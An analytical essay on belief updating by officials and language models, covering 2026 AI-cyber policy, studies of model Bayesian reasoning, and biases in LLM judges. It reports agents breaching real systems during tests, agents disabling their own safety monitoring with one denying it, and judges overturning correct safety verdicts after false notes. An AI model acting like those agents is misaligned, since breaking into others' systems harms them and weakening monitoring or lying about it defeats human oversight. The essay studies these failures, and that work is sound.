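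Suppose a bank regulator thought there was a 20% chance that the model could break into a well-defended bank. A model that could might have a 90% chance of passing the simulation, and one that couldn't might have a 45% chance. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the regulator's probability to 33%. A regulator who jumped to 90% would be treating an undefended network as if it were a well-defended bank. Staying at 20% because the network was artificial would ignore real evidence.

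The institute has also had to shorten its estimate of how quickly AI cyber capabilities double. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Capabilities would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

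Massey and Wu's work predicts that people who underreact to a changing process will be surprised repeatedly in the same direction. Two surprises are weak evidence of underreaction, however, because the second would match the first half the time by chance. The institute's figures also describe past progress, and someone can accurately report a measured trend while privately expecting it to speed up. It was unclear whether the new models marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

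### From a drug-style approval to a voluntary review

For a few weeks, the US government seemed ready to regulate. On May 6, Hassett said the White House was considering an order requiring new models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but pulled out at the last minute.

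Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on June 2, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* attributes the postponement to his concern that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising the country's refusal to burden AI companies with regulation. It invites developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days, compared with 90 days in a leaked draft.

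The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the order might not change what developers do, because most major developers had already agreed to let another government office test their models. It also described the shorter review period as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and others who thought regulation would hurt innovation.

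A government's policy can change without any official changing their mind, because officials hold different beliefs and the balance of power among them can shift. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack at 30% and another puts it at 3%. If the first drafts the order and the second edits it, the policy weakens even though neither adviser's estimate has changed. The sequence from April to June would suggest alarm, greater alarm and then a sudden loss of interest if it reflected one person's opinions, but in a government it need not mean that anyone's beliefs changed. Technology executives had also opposed the earlier version, so the final text is weak evidence of how far anyone's estimate of the danger had moved.

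Parts of the order did respond to the new evidence. It directed agencies to strengthen the defenses of federal systems and critical infrastructure, and called for the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. An official who thought Mythos was dangerous could reasonably have preferred these measures to licensing, because they also protect against models that foreign developers release.

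### AI agents that broke into real systems

Later in 2026, officials had to respond to things AI agents had already done, not just to what a model might do, as with Mythos. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

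Officials can't update on evidence they don't have, so the three months before the government heard about the breach don't count as conservatism. The prime minister wasn't necessarily overreacting by condemning a breach that did little damage, because even a minor breach can be strong evidence that a developer's controls are weak. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the controls are weak, and that an agent would have a 50% chance of breaching a government system within six months if they are weak and a 5% chance if they are sound. The breach has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of weak controls to 71%. The damage could have been small in either case, so someone who judged the incident by its damage alone would update too little.

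Incident counts are a less reliable guide to how dangerous a company's agents are, because they depend on how many agents are in use, how closely the company monitors them and how willing it is to publish. If a company improves its monitoring and finds twice as many problems, its agents may be no more dangerous than before. Observers who treat every extra disclosure as proof of worsening behavior will overreact and give companies a reason to disclose less.

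Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

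This resembles conservatism, but a model could also have updated correctly and acted badly. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and finds evidence 20 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The probability that its surroundings are real should then rise from 1% to 17%. A simulation is still more likely, but a 17% chance of breaking into a stranger's computer is enough reason to stop and ask. We can't tell from the incidents alone whether the models failed to revise their estimate or failed to take a 17% risk seriously.

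Officials who read about the four incidents also had to decide how far to generalize from them. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed one of its models also got into another company's systems during testing. This made it less plausible that the problem was limited to a faulty test setup at Anthropic. The Meta incident was weaker evidence about what agents do in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed them to attack anything.

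OpenAI's next disclosure, on October 20, described two recent cases in which agents took routine requests as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought excessive persistence might be the cause, but had no satisfying explanation. An official should take such a case more seriously than another breach during a hacking test, even if it did less damage, because weaker monitoring also makes future incidents harder to detect, and so makes an absence of further reports less reassuring.

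### The PHP flaws, and an attack that did not come

On October 21, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed.

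The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass attacks had been reported. SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

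If the harm from a break-in would cost 20 times as much as the safeguard, as in the first section's example, operators who saw a 10% chance of a break-in were right to limit access and did not overreact.

The precautions and fixes may also explain why nothing happened. If most large sites protected themselves within days, attackers had fewer targets, and the quiet week is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The decoy servers are better evidence because nobody had protected them. They show that the flaws were exploitable and that attackers were trying to exploit them, but not how many ordinary sites would have been compromised.

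The lack of a mass attack should still lower people's estimates of the danger somewhat. If someone was unsure whether the risk to an unprotected site was 10% or 1%, seeing one site escape would give a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.9, which barely favors 1%. A hundred unprotected sites that escaped count for little more than one, because one attacker with a working method could hit them all. If their risks were independent, the hundred would be overwhelming evidence for the 1% figure.

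A fairer test of whether operators overreact would use many emergencies. In each one, operators would record the probability that an unprotected system would be attacked, and researchers would compare those estimates with what happened to decoys or to sites that were slow to install fixes. If operators said 10% on average and attackers struck in 1% of cases, the operators would have overestimated the risk.

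### Policy that stands still and then lurches

Legislation can be slow for reasons other than lawmakers underreacting to evidence. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy tends to stay nearly constant for long periods and then change abruptly. Lawmakers can attend to only a few subjects at once, and rules such as veto powers block most proposals until pressure builds. Later work on government budgets found the same pattern, with many tiny changes, a few huge ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would predict.

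Institutional friction alone can produce this pattern of delay followed by abrupt change, even when lawmakers' beliefs keep up with the evidence. Suppose the evidence justifies rules that are one step stricter each year, and lawmakers recognize this, but a bill can pass only when the law is four steps behind. The law will stay the same for three years and tighten by four steps in the fourth. Someone who looked only at the law would wrongly conclude that lawmakers ignored the evidence for three years and then panicked.

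Baumgartner and Jones also thought that officials' attention shifts suddenly. Officials may ignore a growing problem while they are busy with others, then treat it as the only thing that matters after a dramatic event. That would be a bias in how they use evidence, and to distinguish it from friction, researchers would need to ask officials for their probability estimates during the quiet years. The Belfer Center's count, in which only one of 211 adverse findings led to binding action, does not distinguish the two either.

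The political scientist Moshe Maor defines overreaction and underreaction by a government's policy rather than its beliefs. In *Policy Overreaction* (2012), he describes an overreaction as a policy whose social costs exceed its benefits. He calls a response to a growing risk an underreaction if it is too slow or too weak. A government with accurate beliefs can therefore still overreact, for example because voters reward visible action. Maor has also argued that leaders sometimes deliberately choose a disproportionate policy to calm the public or deter an opponent.

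The Mythos response shows why the two meanings need to be kept separate. If the danger to critical infrastructure was as serious as Hassett's remarks implied, a voluntary 30-day review may be an underreaction in Maor's sense. The policy could be inadequate even if every official involved read the test results correctly.

### How much evidence to wait for

Some people want governments to wait for stronger evidence before they regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this argument in 2024 when he vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Rules are hard to repeal, so one aimed at the wrong danger can impose costs for years. The experiments with officials strengthen this case. If policymakers barely distinguish a focus group from a randomized trial, a formal standard of evidence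 might protect them from acting on a vivid but weak result.

Stephen Casper, who led the Belfer Center study, had warned against setting that standard too high. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should first help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

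The two sides disagree less about the value of evidence than about whether it will arrive in time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a type of AI system is dangerous, in which case it will do 100 units of harm. A rule that costs 30 units would prevent all the harm still to come, and a study could settle whether the system is dangerous:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 30 |
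| Wait for the study, with 10 units of harm in the meantime if the system is dangerous | 16 |
| Wait for the study, with 60 units of harm in the meantime if the system is dangerous | 36 |
| Wait for a study that nobody carries out | 40 |

Waiting is the best choice in the second row because there is a 60% chance that the study will make the rule unnecessary. In the third row, most of the harm comes too early for the government to wait, so it should act at once. The last row is the one that worries Casper and his colleagues. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence and may gain little from producing more, so a government that waits for it could wait indefinitely.

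Rules that require companies to report incidents or give outside testers access are a partial answer. They are usually less burdensome than restrictions on the technology itself, and they can be worthwhile when harm is too unlikely to justify a ban. Requiring developers to report breaches promptly would also shorten delays like the one in Australia in cases where the developer already knows what happened. Critics can object that reporting rules are burdensome too, and that too many minor reports could make serious ones harder to notice.

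The June order takes a small step in this direction, because early access would let the US government test models before release. But participation is voluntary, and developers with the most worrying results may have the most reason to decline. If they do, officials who get reassuring results from the models they test should be careful about assuming the same of models they haven't tested.

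## How language models update probabilities

After Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Researchers have studied how language models handle evidence in more controlled settings, including coin and urn problems like those psychologists gave to people. Some models updated too little and others too much, and the wording of the question often affected which error they made.

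### How researchers read a model's belief

In these studies, a model's belief is a probability that researchers can measure, whether or not the model believes anything the way a person does. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. Researchers can also look at the probability the model gives each possible next token. If a question offers the answers A and B, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 70%, researchers can take 70% as its belief in A.

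The two methods can give different results. A model that would state a 70% chance for A might still give the letter A a probability near 100%, because A is the better answer. The stated number depends partly on how the model was trained to express confidence.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the next-token probabilities and the stated estimates of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They showed it lists of 64 coin tosses. When the share of heads in a list was ten percentage points higher, the probability it gave to heads as the next token was about seven points higher. That probability hardly changed when the text reported a different chance of heads. The model's stated estimates followed the reported chance closely but hardly responded to the list.

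A third method is to examine a model's internal activity. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card, and trained simple statistical tools to predict that information from the models' internal activity. In four of five tasks, these predictions were more accurate than the models' own answers. An evaluator who only asks a model for a number may therefore underestimate how much it has inferred.

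### Coin flips and model size

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the poker chip experiments for seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one at a time, and repeatedly had to predict the next flip. The researchers read its belief from the probabilities it gave to the answers "heads" and "tails". If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

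(1 + heads) / (2 + flips)

An observer can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record of flips, then calculating the share of heads. Suppose the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The estimate is 50% before any flips and rises to 67% (4/6) after three heads in four flips, 73% (16/22) after 15 in 20, and 74.5% (76/102) after 75 in 100. By this standard, a model that estimates 60% after the 20 flips has updated too little, and one that estimates 95% has updated too much.

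The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the biased coins from the fair one more clearly, but their probabilities often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

Some of the overshoot may come from asking the model to predict the next flip. Someone who is 73% sure of heads will be right most often by always answering "heads". A model that gives "heads" a 95% probability could therefore be choosing the more likely answer rather than overestimating the coin's bias.

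That explanation works less well for another test, in which models rated how urgently a patient needed care. They often classified "urgent" cases as emergencies, with error rates between 54% and 95%. But models could also overrate urgency out of caution, so this isn't clear evidence of overreaction either.

In a third test, the models saw a user's film ratings, judged which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type better, but their rating predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is no overlap, the distance for user types fell from 61 in the smallest Llama model to 45 in the largest, while the distance for ratings rose from 28 to 53. This resembles the gap between inferring and forecasting that Fan and colleagues found in people, but a tendency to pick the most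 likely rating could also explain the models' results.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own probabilities are consistent with Bayes' theorem. For example, they measured how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare, and how much this changed after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They compared the change with the likelihood ratio, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to that sentence given each favourite author.

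Larger models' updates were more consistent with Bayes' rule. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between the updates Bayes' rule required and the updates they observed. This score rose from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters. Across all models, the score had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size.

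Correlation does not measure whether updates were the right size, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation. The slope of observed against expected updates does measure size, and it was below 1 for every model, ranging from 0.295 to 0.482 among those with published figures. A model with a slope of 0.482 would treat a likelihood ratio of 4 as about 2. The slope corresponds to the weight on the evidence in Grether's equation, where the pooled estimates for people were similar, at 0.38 and 0.53.

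The true slopes may be closer to 1, because random error in the estimated likelihood ratios would flatten them. Imran and colleagues also found smaller slopes when the evidence was an unlikely sentence, and suspect this contributed to the small updates.

Both studies found that larger models are better at identifying what evidence supports, but their results differ on whether these models update too much. Imran and colleagues tested models trained only to predict text, whereas the BayesBench models had also been trained to follow instructions. Samanta and colleagues cite earlier findings that such training makes models overconfident. Testing the same models before and after this training would show whether it turns underreaction into overreaction.

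### Reasoning alone and reasoning from new data

In real forecasts, nobody knows the correct update, so He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the martingale property. They had models reason about many questions and fitted this line to the results:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The Martingale Score, M, is the slope from a regression of the change in a model's probability on its starting probability. It should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. If M is 0.1 and the regression's constant is −0.05, a claim that starts at 80% rises by three percentage points on average, and one that starts at 20% falls by three. A negative score means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as happens when someone overreacts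 to new evidence.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate the belief expressed at each step of a model's written reasoning. They averaged the scores over six models:

| Task | Average score per step | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Debatable opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.090 to 0.116 |
| Deciding whether to accept a scientific paper | 0.086 | 0.074 to 0.098 |
| Forecasting events | 0.037 | 0.026 to 0.048 |

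The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. Telling models to think critically lowered the average only from 0.075 to 0.072. But when two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the scores was significantly different from zero. In forecasting, higher scores went with less accurate predictions. At a score of about 0.04, models did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

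A positive score does not prove that the reasoning changed the model's belief. Written arguments often start cautiously and build to a conclusion, so a model's text can show growing confidence even if the model would have given the same confident answer immediately. Asking the model for a probability before any reasoning, in a separate conversation, would help check this.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three Chinese models on problems such as finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments and saw the results. Another model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to be part of the best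 combination.

All five models overreacted to the data. Their Martingale Scores were negative, and their beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, which also indicates overreaction under Augenblick and Rabin's test. The first results moved beliefs about three times as much as later ones did. The models overreacted even when meaningless labels replaced the chemical names, so mistaken beliefs about chemistry can't fully explain the overreaction.

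Measurement error can make a rational reasoner look as if it overreacts. If the rating of a model's belief is too high in one round, an accurate rating in the next will look like a fall, and if it is too low, an accurate rating will look like a rise. Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the ratings have random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A rational model would then get a score of −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01), or −0.2.

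Akke and colleagues corrected for this error with a standard statistical method that also uses the belief from one round earlier. The correction moved a simulated rational agent's score from −0.035 to 0.002, but the real models still overreacted after it. Random error also can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because it would have lowered the scores in that study.

The two findings may be compatible. He and colleagues studied how beliefs changed as models developed their own arguments, while Akke and colleagues gave models new results from outside. A model could become more confident in its starting view when it reasons alone and still abandon that view too quickly when it receives new data. But the studies also used different models and tasks, which could explain the different results. To separate these explanations, researchers could test one model on a single question,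 alternating rounds of reasoning alone with rounds of new data.

### Clinging to an answer and giving in to advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both conservatism and overreaction in one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked Gemma which of two latitudes was correct for a city and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then told it that another model, which they had invented, had chosen the same latitude or the other one, and gave that model's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. Finally, they asked Gemma the question again, sometimes showing it its first answer and sometimes hiding it.

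If the model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall from 3:1 to 9:7, a probability of 56%. If the adviser agrees, they should rise to 7:1, or 87.5%. When its first answer was hidden, the model moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. In this example, it would end at about 27% after disagreement and 89% after agreement.

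The model often changed its answer even when the advice carried no information. When an adviser that was right half the time on two-answer questions disagreed with it, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Some of these changes were random, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Still, people did much better in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, where hardly any of them changed their estimates after seeing the uninformative card.

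The model changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it provided no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

The model overreacts to disagreement but also favors its first answer when it can see it, and in that case the two errors partly cancel. After opposing advice, its final confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. An evaluator who tested only the visible case would find mild conservatism and miss the overreaction.

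GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models defer too much to criticism. However, simple sycophancy should also make a model overreact to agreement, and Gemma hardly did.

People show some of the same behavior. They often become more confident in a choice after making it, and the belief-adjustment model of financial auditors predicts that confident people overreact to contrary evidence.

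### Newer models and urn problems

Most of these findings come from models that developers have since replaced. BayesBench used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Imran and colleagues included models as old as GPT-2. The entrenchment results come from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and the advice experiment relied mainly on Gemma 3. The models in the biochemistry study are much closer to current ones, but they also have successors.

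Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They told each model the mix of red and blue chips in two urns, how likely each urn was to be chosen, and the color of a chip drawn from the chosen urn, and instructed it to use Bayes' rule. The models calculated the probability almost exactly in nine of ten combinations of model and settings. The exception was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The other models showed none of the conservatism that people show with poker chips, at least when they are given the odds and told which rule to use.

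The models made errors when they had to decide how far to trust a source. Another participant reported the color of a second chip. The report was true 80% of the time, but the models weren't told this and had to estimate its reliability. If the urns are 70% and 30% red, a report of red from a fully reliable source has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. At 80% reliability, the urns produce a report of red 62% and 38% of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.6. At 50% reliability, the ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence about which urn was used.

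The larger of two GPT-5.6 versions nearly always either ignored the report or trusted it completely. With little time to reason, it gave the report no weight in 39% of sessions and complete trust in 59%. Its average estimate of the report's reliability was about 80%, which was correct, but it almost never gave an estimate near 80% in a single session. Claude Opus 5 never dismissed a report and on average trusted it somewhat too much.

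A single answer of 50% can be rational, because a model with no information about a source still needs a starting estimate. A response that depends on irrelevant details is harder to defend. Given identical evidence, the smaller GPT-5.6 version at its high reasoning setting dismissed the report 46% of the time when the prompt described the participant as Black and 9% when it described the participant as white.

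Telling the model to be careful made this worse. When the researchers warned the smaller version, at its low setting, that reports were "not always accurate", it trusted the reports it used only slightly less but dismissed about twice as many. Feedback worked better. In each round, the researchers scored the estimates and revealed whether each report was true. After twelve rounds, both GPT-5.6 versions and Claude Sonnet 5 had moved to between 74% and 80%.

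Newer models can also misjudge how much evidence they already have. Li and colleagues tested nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, some of them released in 2026. Each model saw a record of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. The researchers used the change in the model's estimate after the new tosses to calculate how many new tosses it treated the old record as being worth. The correct value was 64 in both formats, but the results ranged from 20 to 53 for a list and from 9 to 151 for a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

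To see how much this matters, suppose half of the 64 tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are. By the formula from the coin task, the next estimate should be:

| How many tosses the old record counts as | Probability of heads after the new tosses |
|---|---|
| 9 (the lowest value for a summary) | 65% |
| 20 (the lowest value for a list) | 61% |
| 64 (correct) | 55% |
| 151 (the highest value for a summary) | 52% |

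The first two models would overreact to the new tosses and the last would underreact, though all had the same evidence. When the researchers had models write out the counts before answering, the models gave the old record the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses in either format. But they followed the written count even when it was wrong, so an evaluator who relies on this method needs to check the count.

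Li and colleagues compare these results to the neglect of sample size that Griffin and Tversky described in people. The resemblance is closest in the smaller models, which gave a summary about the same weight whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. Models also seem to overreact to weak evidence, as people do. Akke and colleagues cite a card-drawing study that found this pattern.

The order of evidence affects models too. Financial auditors tend to overweight the latest results, whereas Sobotka and colleagues found that their models' internal beliefs gave too much weight to both the first and the most recent events in a game, and drifted further from Bayes' rule as the game went on. This error is easier to check for in a model than in a person, because a model won't remember the first attempt when an evaluator starts a new conversation. The evaluator can present the same results in a different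 order and compare the answers.

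## Language models as judges of other models' work

A developer that runs thousands of safety tests on a model can't have people read every result, so it often uses another language model, called an LLM judge, to grade them. The judge receives a response, or a record of an AI agent's actions, and a rubric with questions such as whether the agent exceeded its instructions. It returns a score or a label, and the developer adds these up. If the judge starts labeling 23% of doubtful responses unsafe instead of 33%, the tested model looks safer even though it hasn't changed.

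A judge's prompt often contains more than the work itself, such as a score from an earlier round, a label from a cheaper model that screened the results first, or a reviewer's comment. This information can cause anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later judgment toward it. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Unlike the number on the wheel, an earlier score may be informative, so a judge has to decide how much weight to give it.

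### An earlier score in view

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were competent but unexceptional answers to tasks such as summarizing, reviewing code and writing stories. Judges saw a text on its own, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

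They collected about 185,000 valid scores. Seven of the eight judges marked lower when they saw an earlier score than when they saw the text alone:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
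| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | No clear change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No clear change | No clear change |

The size of the effect is less certain than a reader might expect from the number of scores, because there were only 20 texts. The 95% interval for Claude runs from −0.25 to −1.14. The effect was also much weaker for code reviews than for the other tasks.

A lower mark was not necessarily a mistake, because the judges didn't know that the earlier score was random, and a revision may well have some of the same faults as a failed draft. On one summary, GPT-4.1's average fell from 4.25 to 3.82 when the model saw earlier scores that averaged about 2.5. This is roughly the drop expected if it gave the earlier score a quarter of the weight and its own reading the rest. Whether a quarter is too much depends on how reliable the first scorer was and how much the author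 had revised, and the prompt contained no information about either.

GPT-4.1's response to one of the stories is harder to defend. It gave the story a 5 when it saw the text alone and an average of 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. The first digit of its score was a 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If an earlier score should get a fifth of the weight, a 3.9 should lower a 5 to about 4.8 and a 1.0 to 4.2. A judge that answers 4.4 both times overreacts to the 3.9 and underreacts to the 1.0, much as people did with weak and strong cards in the experiments by Augenblick and colleagues. But this was one story, and only one of the three other models tested this way showed a similar pattern.

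Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had put each item into one of three categories, and an older AI classifier had agreed with them on 219 and disagreed on 222. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's 222 errors when it saw no earlier label, but only 25 when it saw the classifier's wrong label, a drop of 48%. For the other 219 items, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label they had made up. It had classified 167 of these items correctly on its own, and it switched to the false label on 17 (10%).

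Every label that GPT-4.1 saw was wrong, so these results show how much a wrong label hurts, but not whether judges do better without earlier labels. In normal use, about half of the classifier's labels would be right and might help. With the labels shown, GPT-4.1 would make 23 fewer corrections, but its total score would stay the same if seeing the right label raised its score on the other 219 items from 167 to 190.

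GPT-4.1 gave the classifier's label too much weight relative to the item. This is conservatism if the label is the prior and the item is the new evidence, but overreaction if GPT-4.1's own reading of the item is the prior and the label is the new evidence.

If the classifier's errors fall evenly on the other two categories, it is twice as likely to choose a category when that category is correct as when either of the others is. A judge that initially puts 60% on one category and 30% on the classifier's choice should therefore consider the two equally likely after seeing the label. A judge that starts with 80% and 10% should keep its verdict.

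A judge may also see its own earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model can favor its own visible answer and still overreact to opposing advice. To check whether the model was merely copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer about three quarters of the time, so it was still using the question, but it kept the wrong answer the rest of the time on a task it could do perfectly.

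### Judges that can check the facts

Some judges have tools for gathering their own evidence, which should make them harder to mislead. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges on nearly a thousand records of AI agents' work on tasks such as reorganizing files, changing databases, researching claims online and fixing software. The judges could run code, query databases or search the web, depending on the task, and the researchers had reliable checks of whether the agent had succeeded.

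Each judge assessed each record three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then had the judge assess the record three more times, with an added note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note | Accuracy with the note |
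|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |

All four judges were more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one, but three of them still became less accurate. They had started with roughly three correct verdicts for every wrong one, so the notes could make many more verdicts wrong than they could correct. Opus lost 287 correct verdicts and gained 150.

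Deferring to an expert can be rational. If a judge is 75% sure that an agent succeeded and an expert who is right 95% of the time disagrees, the judge's probability should fall to 14%. The judges did not know how accurate the expert was and had no reason to think the note was false.

Deferring to the expert is harder to justify once the judge has checked the facts. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With a note claiming that the agent had definitely failed, the judge confirmed the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then deferred to the expert and failed the work with 70% confidence.

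The judge had in effect lowered its probability that the agent had succeeded from 99% to 30%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 231 against success. To justify that drop, the expert would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time. If the expert were right 95% of the time, the judge should still have been 84% sure of success.

Brown and colleagues use the term "over-trust" for cases where the judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then abandons it. Three people independently reviewed 97 verdicts that were wrongly overturned because of a note, and attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to too little investigation and 9% to invented evidence.

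Telling a judge to investigate more would therefore not prevent most of these errors. The two Claude judges gave up correct verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated longer, while the other two judges did so less often in longer runs. The Claude judges may have spent longest on ambiguous records, where a judge's mind is also easiest to change, so this doesn't show that investigating made them worse.

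A comment from the confident expert overturned 26% of correct verdicts, and even one from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 8%. Some of the 8% may be random variation, because if a judge assesses a record correctly 80% of the time, the majority of three attempts will still be wrong about 10% of the time.

In four of the five sets of tasks, false notes alleging failure overturned correct verdicts more often than false notes alleging success did (53% versus 14% on web research). The exception was software fixes, where false notes turned 36% of correct failing verdicts into passes and 21% of correct passes into failures. In safety work, a wrong pass is usually more dangerous than a wrong failure because it can let a flawed system through.

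### Influences that judges don't mention

In the database case, the judge's explanation showed that it had deferred to the expert, but other influences don't appear in a judge's explanation. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They labeled each text with a date or a type of author, then swapped the labels and asked again.

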